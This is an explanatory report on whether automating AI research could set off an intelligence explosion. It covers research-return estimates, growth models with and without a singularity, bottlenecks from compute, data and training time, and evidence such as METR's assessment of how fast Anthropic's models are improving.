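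Most of these estimates also measure training efficiency, which is how much compute it takes to produce a model of a given quality. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, which is how much compute a trained model needs to do a task. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Combined with data on training efficiency, this gives an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates gives r as 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

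### Many researchers or better ones

In the standard model, enough additional researchers can make up for any lack of talent. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, which increases when AI gets better or cheaper at tasks it can already do.

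An explosion then requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more of the work it can already do, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Full automation is not necessary, as long as the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks quickly enough.

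That share is hard to observe, because nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. If research work divides into long and short tasks as Tadepalli assumes, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do. This gives returns on capability of 3.45, above the threshold of 1, although the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

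Tadepalli then drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. That figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns of the two in 80% of the draws, a more robust result because it does not depend on where the threshold lies. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Published figures for that rate differ by a factor of ten.

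### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how fast progress might become after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months if the first takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates of training efficiency. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

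The result assumes that r stays constant while software becomes about 370 times as efficient, and that nothing else slows progress. It is also fragile because the speed of the acceleration depends on λ and β separately, and Ho and Whitfill warn that their data cannot provide good estimates of the individual exponents. They consider values of λ above 1 unrealistic, since doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the pace. If r stays the same but λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of seventeen. If λ is 0.6, it takes about 37 months, which is still fast but gives more than twice as much warning.

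Existing estimates of r also come from years when compute grew rapidly, and Chan and colleagues accept that this probably makes them too high for a world with fixed hardware. To cover the case where experiments need compute as well as labour, Ho and Whitfill divide r by about three, which puts all their estimates below 1. Other omissions bias estimates downward. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run, for example, and more capable systems may be worth more than an equal number of extra copies.

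Using the same exponents and first doubling, Li, Gao and colleagues calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) that the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. The tenfold pace arrives only about two months before that point, where the model breaks down. Chan and colleagues do not take the infinity literally, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

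A model that fails at its endpoint can still be useful before then. Exponential growth, for example, describes the early spread of a disease well but not its end. But the equation comes from economies growing at a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it at speeds close to those of the seventeenth month.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the standard model, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this comes from the decision to write the growth equation as a power of A. He replaces the power with an unspecified function, dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long A takes to climb from its starting value A₀ to infinity. Each small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time is the sum of those steps:

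∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) is always positive and the integral is finite, the growth is singular. If f(A) is a power of A, this happens whenever the exponent is above 1. The function f(A) = A log A rises faster than A but more slowly than any of those higher powers. It produces faster than exponential growth, but the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity. Instead, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, a pattern called doubly exponential growth.

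This could happen if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because people learn a little from each other's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation for that reason. Although he is one of the people most associated with the word "singularity", he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In the continuous model, the gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and a little duplicated effort would be enough to move the process out of it. Ord admits that the idea would be little more than an interesting footnote if progress were continuous.

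### Generation time

In practice, someone has to design, train and test a better AI system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of improvement the generation time. In the standard model it is effectively zero, because every tiny gain in A immediately speeds up research.

Suppose dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1. If A grows continuously, it reaches infinity at time 1. If the gains instead arrive in rounds that each last one unit of time, so that A increases by A² at the end of every round, A is only 2 at time 1. It then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. This growth is doubly exponential, but A cannot reach infinity by any given date, because only finitely many rounds have taken place by then and each has added a finite amount. The same is true for any f(A), however steep, and for any process in which the rounds cannot become shorter than some minimum.

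For a singularity, the rounds themselves have to shrink towards zero, and they have to do so quickly. Let Tₙ be the length of round n, and ΔAₙ the amount by which A rises in it. Ord's Singularity Theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

The proof is that without the first condition, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and without the second, A has a ceiling however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds happen before some date, and together they raise A past every level. Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many steps.

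The ideal example is Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which AI researchers take over the design of the processors they run on. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In the series, the speed becomes infinite after four years. This would not happen in reality, because by the 21st doubling the researchers would have to design, manufacture and move onto a new generation of chips in about one minute.

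How much A rises in each round hardly matters for the theorem. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. The first loop never reaches infinity at a finite date, because its total time, the sum of 1/n, grows without limit. The second does, because the sum of 1/n^1.01 is finite. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same distinction in Solomonoff's argument, where a singularity follows if the machines' speed rises with the square of the generation number, but not if it rises in proportion to that number.

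Li and colleagues reach a matching conclusion using a different method. They keep the standard equation but make research depend on the AI that existed a fixed time earlier, to account for a delay in deployment. Any fixed delay, however short, rules out a singularity. If r is above 1, growth is still doubly exponential, because the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in every delay period.

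Ord concludes that a successful feedback loop normally produces super-exponential growth without a singularity, and that singular growth is hard to achieve. The argument is convincing because a generation time of zero is physically absurd. But it mostly just rules out infinite growth, and people might find the non-singular version no easier to keep up with. In one of Ord's examples, an AI measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. This growth is not singular, but his formula for it, e^(0.05t²), implies a rise of about 1,300-fold in a year. He also notes that if AI merely made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year.

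### How an explosion would end

If the generation time cannot fall to zero, it has to stop falling somewhere. The loops in AI research run at very different speeds. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months to develop a better training method, and seconds to improve the surrounding program that turns a model into an agent. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that kept rewriting its surrounding program without changing the model would probably run out of improvements soon. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep making their own training faster, which would shorten one of the slow loops, but they did not suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

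On the assumption that each round improves A by about the same percentage, Ord expects four phases:

1. AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds become shorter. The growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

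Only the second phase resembles the standard model with r above 1. Over the whole curve, A is limited first in how quickly it can grow and later in how high it can go. The simplest equation with a ceiling is the logistic one, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, in which the second term is tiny at first and cancels the growth when A reaches K. The ceiling might be the greatest possible intelligence, but Ord lists several limits that could come sooner, including the best that neural networks can do, the best that silicon chips can do, and a lack of training data on subjects that people rarely write down. An explosion could therefore happen and still end far short of the perfect reasoner that some discussions assume.

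These phases are a reasoned guess, and there is no data on how long any of them would last. They would also be hard to recognise in progress. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how f(A) behaves as A grows without limit, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Ord treats a measured return above 1 as some evidence of a singularity, and suggests that companies should also report how long their rounds take.

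Li and colleagues model how an ideal observer could distinguish accelerating improvement from steady growth. Improvements arrive at random intervals, and the observer sees every one and knows the original pace. If each improvement raises A by 10% and the exponents are those of Chan and colleagues, Li's formula implies that the observer needs to see roughly 30 improvements to tell the difference with 5% error. In that model, this would take about 11 of the 17 months before the singularity. Real observers see product launches and benchmark scores rather than every improvement, so they would need longer.

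### What the curve measures

All of this assumes that A can be measured as a single number. That is reasonable for efficiency, but an explosion of efficiency is not quite an explosion of intelligence. Ord suggests that "labour explosion" is a more accurate name for what the standard model describes, because its AI systems become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill remark that endless copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably make little difference to the world. Ord thinks the model may still serve as a lower limit, because AI researchers could also work on intelligence whenever that was more productive.

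The threshold of 1 depends on this choice because it comes from the step L = C × A, in which doubling A doubles the labour. This holds exactly if A is inference efficiency, since the same machines run twice as many researchers. If A is training efficiency, a doubling gives a better model instead of more copies, and Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to count that as twice the labour. If labour rises only with the square root of A, the exponent in the growth equation becomes 1 + λ/2 − β, and r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. None of the central estimates in the table is that high. If better models are worth more than extra copies, the threshold falls below 1.

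Measuring intelligence directly is harder. Even if everyone agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide how much more. The chess ratings in Thorstad's evidence have this problem. The usual Elo scale is logarithmic, so when chess programs improve in a roughly straight line on it, their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow roughly exponentially.

Claims that progress is "exponential" or "accelerating" are incomplete unless they specify the scale. If a measure of progress A grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that logarithm grows linearly. Ord finds that singular growth is much less sensitive to changes of scale. If A goes to infinity by some date, so do log A and any other measure that is unbounded whenever A is. People who use different scales of this kind must therefore agree on whether progress is heading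 for a singularity, even if they disagree about whether it is accelerating.

Some measures do not rise together in this way. A system that makes mistakes at random, on average once every M hours, has about a 37% chance of finishing a one-hour task without a mistake if M is 1, 90% if M is 10 and 99% if M is 100. If M went to infinity, the success rate would reach 100%, which is not impossible, so the infinity would come from the choice of scale. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where Karl Schwarzschild's equations of 1916 contained an infinity that physicists later traced to his coordinates.

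METR's time horizon resembles M in this respect. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer tasks in METR's collection, however long, but could still be poor at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas.

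## What could slow the improvement

Even if r is above 1, AI researchers also need machines for experiments, training data, time for training to finish and, for now, people to do the tasks that AI cannot. The equation in the previous section leaves out these inputs. With fixed hardware, a company could multiply its AI researchers without gaining any of these inputs, and whichever ran short would then limit how fast AI improved.

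### Compute for experiments

AI research is largely experimental, so a million extra researchers might achieve little if they all had to wait for the same computers. To test a new training method, researchers train one model with it and another without it, then compare them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

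Economists describe this kind of constraint with a constant-elasticity production function. For compute K and research labour L, with equal weights, it is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the research effort that compute and labour produce together, and it replaces L in the growth equation. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of machines. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so extra researchers help less and less, and Y never passes a ceiling that depends on the amount of compute.

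Suppose K stays at 1 and L starts at 1, so Y also starts at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1 + 1/L). Multiplying labour by 100 raises Y to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. At an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes Y = (½ + ½√L)², and the same increase in labour raises Y to about 30.

| Elasticity σ | Y with 10 times the labour | Y with 100 times | Y with 10,000 times | Ceiling |
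|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes a sceptical argument from Epoch AI based on US manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch argued that if AI research were similar, a software-driven explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

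*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how σ changes the condition for an explosion when AI does all the research labour and the compute for experiments stays fixed. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in the formula, so a weight of one-third raises the threshold to 3. Ho and Whitfill's division by three comes from this case. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. If ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

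### Two estimates with opposite answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies divided their research spending between people and compute. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute will shift its spending heavily towards compute. The size of that shift gives σ. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the rental rates of AI chips.

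When compute is measured by its raw quantity, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two would be strong substitutes. When compute is instead measured by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used to train its largest models, the estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

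Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if compute could replace researchers. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept spending more even as these experiments became more expensive, so they probably cannot do without them.

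The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used one-third as much compute for research as for training. The error would not matter if the true ratio were different but constant. If it changed a lot, however, the estimate based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of those experiments constant for the whole decade.

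### Whether experiments have to grow

The disagreement depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Since both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and an explosion again requires only that r exceed 1. This is Forethought's reply to the compute objection. But if experiments are useful only when they are close in size to the newest models, the number of useful experiments stays fixed while the number of researchers rises, because the efficiency gain also makes the newest models effectively larger by the same factor.

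Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also calls it a crux whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Some of the most important improvements are hard to recognise on small models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute. Tadepalli cites researchers who retrained older designs with and without individual innovations. They could account for a roughly 6,900-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale and a factor of only about 2.6 was independent of scale.

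Some evidence also suggests that small experiments are enough. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and might learn to do it better. Forethought adds that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but it is less convincing if much of what looked like algorithmic progress came from applying a few ideas at larger scale, a possibility that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises.

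Forethought also objects to borrowing elasticities from the rest of the economy. Economists usually estimate them where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding more workers, but not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in a company were as good as its best employee.

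Forethought thinks a σ between 0.83 and 1 is most likely for AI research, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, end unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. At 0.83, progress could still be up to 32 times as fast as today. This limit would matter little at first but a lot later, since 10,000 times the labour gives 15 times the research effort at 0.83 and 100 times at 1. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, Forethought estimated a 10–40% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

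A company could measure σ much more directly. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much their progress depends on the budget. They also suggest testing the same innovations at several model sizes to see how many work only at large scale.

### Tasks that people still have to do

A shortage of human labour would act in the same way as a shortage of machines if people remained essential to part of the work. Tadepalli's model, which treats research tasks as complements, gives the limit. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and there is unlimited AI labour to do them, research output can rise to at most this multiple of what people achieve alone:

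1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If σ is zero and AI does 90% of the tasks, research can speed up at most tenfold, the same limit as for Thorstad's program in which engineers could improve only nine-tenths of the running time. At Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, the limit is about sixfold when AI does half the tasks and about 370-fold when it does 90%. The last few human tasks can therefore limit what even a huge amount of AI labour achieves, but each one that AI takes over raises the limit steeply.

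Tadepalli finds that tasks needing people are less likely to prevent an intelligence explosion than slow efficiency gains. In the main calibration, each doubling of research input cuts the share of tasks that need people by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit elevenfold. Efficiency was the weaker channel in 80% of the simulated draws. Slow efficiency gains alone prevented an explosion in 37% of the draws, and slow automation of human tasks alone did so in 7%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

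Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so the 49% of draws that ended in an explosion do not account for the compute bottleneck. Including experiments could only lower that figure. Including AI systems with better research judgement than any person, which the model also leaves out, could raise it. The tasks behind METR's time horizon have definite goals, so Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly AI takes over human work could be too optimistic about jobs such as deciding which problem is worth solving.

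Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven progress might produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the total compute, and that AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Some improvements also have limited potential. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. The researchers expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as inventing a new network design. An early acceleration could therefore fade once AI had used up the improvements that were easy to check.

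### When chips and the wider economy join in

Some of these limits loosen if the supply of hardware can grow. AI systems can also do research on chips, and a company that earns more from AI can buy more machines. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of sectors where progress in one makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

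An example with two sectors shows how the loops combine. Suppose a 1% rise in the level of software makes software improve 0.5% faster and chips 0.6% faster, while a 1% rise in the level of chips makes chips improve 0.5% faster and software 0.6% faster. Neither sector can accelerate alone, because 0.5 is less than 1. But if both levels rise by 1%, each sector improves 1.1% faster, and growth accelerates. If each sector's effect on the other were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the total would be 0.9, and growth would slow down. For any number of sectors, Cunningham and colleagues show that growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these elasticities exceeds 1.

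*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson and colleagues, puts numbers on their condition for explosive growth. It would be met if AI automated 13% of the tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have been unusually mild in hardware. This is compatible with Thorstad's point that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times.

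In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Both that result and the 13% threshold assume an elasticity of 1 between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks from human work. With an elasticity below 1, each additional AI worker would add less than the last, and growth would trail off. Davidson and colleagues show that automating new tasks quickly enough can outweigh this effect. But Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow progress. Even without bottlenecks, an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity. The network model makes claim 2 more plausible but offers less support for claim 4, since much of its extra growth depends on designing chips and building factories and data centres.

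### Data and feedback

Language models learned mostly from text that people wrote, and companies cannot make people write faster by buying more machines. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress past 2028. Expert demonstrations are another source of training data, but people may struggle to demonstrate a task that an AI system already does better than they can.

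How much this matters depends on where past progress came from. Epoch AI suspects that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may have come from better data. If so, further gains depend on finding or making more good data, and extra researchers with new ideas might help less than the historical record implies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an opposing study that found most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from existing data. If that is right, data would be less of a bottleneck.

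Models can also make some of their own training data. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, describes a system called Absolute Zero that invents reasoning problems and checks them by running code. In another system, R-Zero, a "challenger" model sets problems for a "solver", and training improves both in turn. Companies also pay for new material. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reports that firms such as Scale AI work with specialists to build realistic, automatically marked practice tasks, which laboratories use to train their agents. Better models can then help prepare more tasks.

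These methods work best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can quickly check the results. Without such a check, a model may train on its own mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that models asked to correct themselves without outside evidence sometimes get worse. They also warn that errors can build up from one round of improvement to the next.

Much of AI research falls on the favourable side of this divide, so a lack of human text may do little to stop AI from getting better at it. In biology, by contrast, a new drug has to work in cells, then in animals and people, and the results are slow, noisy and expensive. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities can accelerate without the broad ones doing so, as with Chalmers's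 G and H.

### The length of a training run

The longest training runs take three months or more, which limits how short the generation time can be, even if better researchers have more ideas in the meantime. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate for full automation, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do today, so a model that took that long to train would be badly out of date when it was finished. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop and similarly concludes that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit once research is fast enough.

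They could shorten the runs, though. Eth and Davidson think this is possible because better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Whitfill and Wu mention an early example from Google DeepMind, whose AlphaEvolve agent found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%. If training became four times as efficient, a company could train a model as good as its last one in about three weeks instead of three months, or spend the full three months and get a better model. It couldn't get both benefits in full, so an explosion made of very short rounds would have smaller improvements in each round.

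Developers can also improve a system after the main training run by giving the same model more reinforcement learning, better tools or a better surrounding program. Chan and colleagues note that developers can do this many times without repeating the main run. Such changes could speed up research between major runs, but nobody knows how far they can go before a new model is needed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

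The whole field need not move at the pace of one company's training runs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* argues that research across many organisations can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research does so alone, provided they share their improvements. Companies whose training runs finish at different times could then learn from each other's results more often than they finish runs of their own. But they would have to share methods that they have strong commercial reasons to keep secret.

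## How far AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies' secrecy about their methods also makes the feedback loop hard to measure, because the companies hold most of the evidence and decide what to publish. Their figures also differ in what they measure, with some counting how much of the work AI does and others recording how much faster employees think they have become. Claim 1, that AI speeds up AI research, depends on how quickly the models improve. In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

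### What the companies count

Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. This is a large change in how people there work, but it does not speed up research proportionally. Suppose writing code takes a third of a researcher's time. If AI did 80% of the coding instantly and everything else took as long as before, the researcher would get about 36% more done.

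Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The timing of the increase is more informative than its size. Output per engineer was steady from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when the models could run code themselves, and climbed faster in 2026 once they could work alone for longer.

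A closer measure of autonomy is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of the company's data in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, leads the company's research by mid-2027. The share was only 1% in March, so the trend is a weak basis for predicting a date. People probably handed over the easiest work first, and the remaining 74% may include the decisions that determine whether the rest is worth doing.

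In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an automated research intern, a milestone that the company had set and judged itself. Its use of compute is harder to dismiss. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Chips used this way are not available for experiments, so the company evidently thinks the coding is worth the lost experiments. But a share can grow 100-fold only if it starts at 1% or less, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how large it is now. OpenAI also announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller one, saving researchers several weeks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found no mention of this in the 81-page document that OpenAI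 published on the model's abilities and risks.

### How much faster employees feel

Companies can also ask employees how much faster AI makes them, but the answers vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported gains of about 4 times in April 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic employees voting with emoji in informal polls put the average at about 12 times.

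There are good reasons to distrust these numbers. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. An employee who finishes tasks 12 times faster may also be choosing different tasks. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Some of the extra experiments are presumably ones that had seemed least promising.

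A randomised experiment can measure how much AI speeds up work without relying on developers' impressions. METR had programmers submit real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In 2025 its results suggested that AI made experienced developers slower. By February 2026, METR (2026) was finding the experiment hard to repeat because developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will understate the gain, whereas surveys probably overstate it.

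### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoided some of these problems by looking at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records of how they performed.

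The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
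| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the wider range comes from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks, and that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lowest resulting estimate, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration. The estimate that includes other developers' models also gives reason for caution. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025.

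Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data as a single jump, at a model called Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. The newest unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend and make a lasting change of pace look more likely. People outside the company would therefore have missed some of the best evidence of acceleration, however well they analysed its product launches.

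METR's overall judgement also drew on interviews and other internal data, and not everyone on its team agreed with it. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where a model's answers are easy to grade.

METR then had to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. Factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but this is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff had not reached a consensus.

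Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case is therefore weaker than a published experiment, though still much stronger than a company's statement about itself.

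The private evidence did matter in at least one case. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, and said that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

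Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market when METR published its assessment. The company wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automating the research is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic has an incentive to overstate the speedup, because investors may pay more for a company whose research is accelerating, and an incentive to understate it, because the same news gives governments a reason to intervene. METR kept control of its conclusions, so the listing is a better reason to be careful with Anthropic's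 own figures than to dismiss METR's.

### The labour behind a doubled pace

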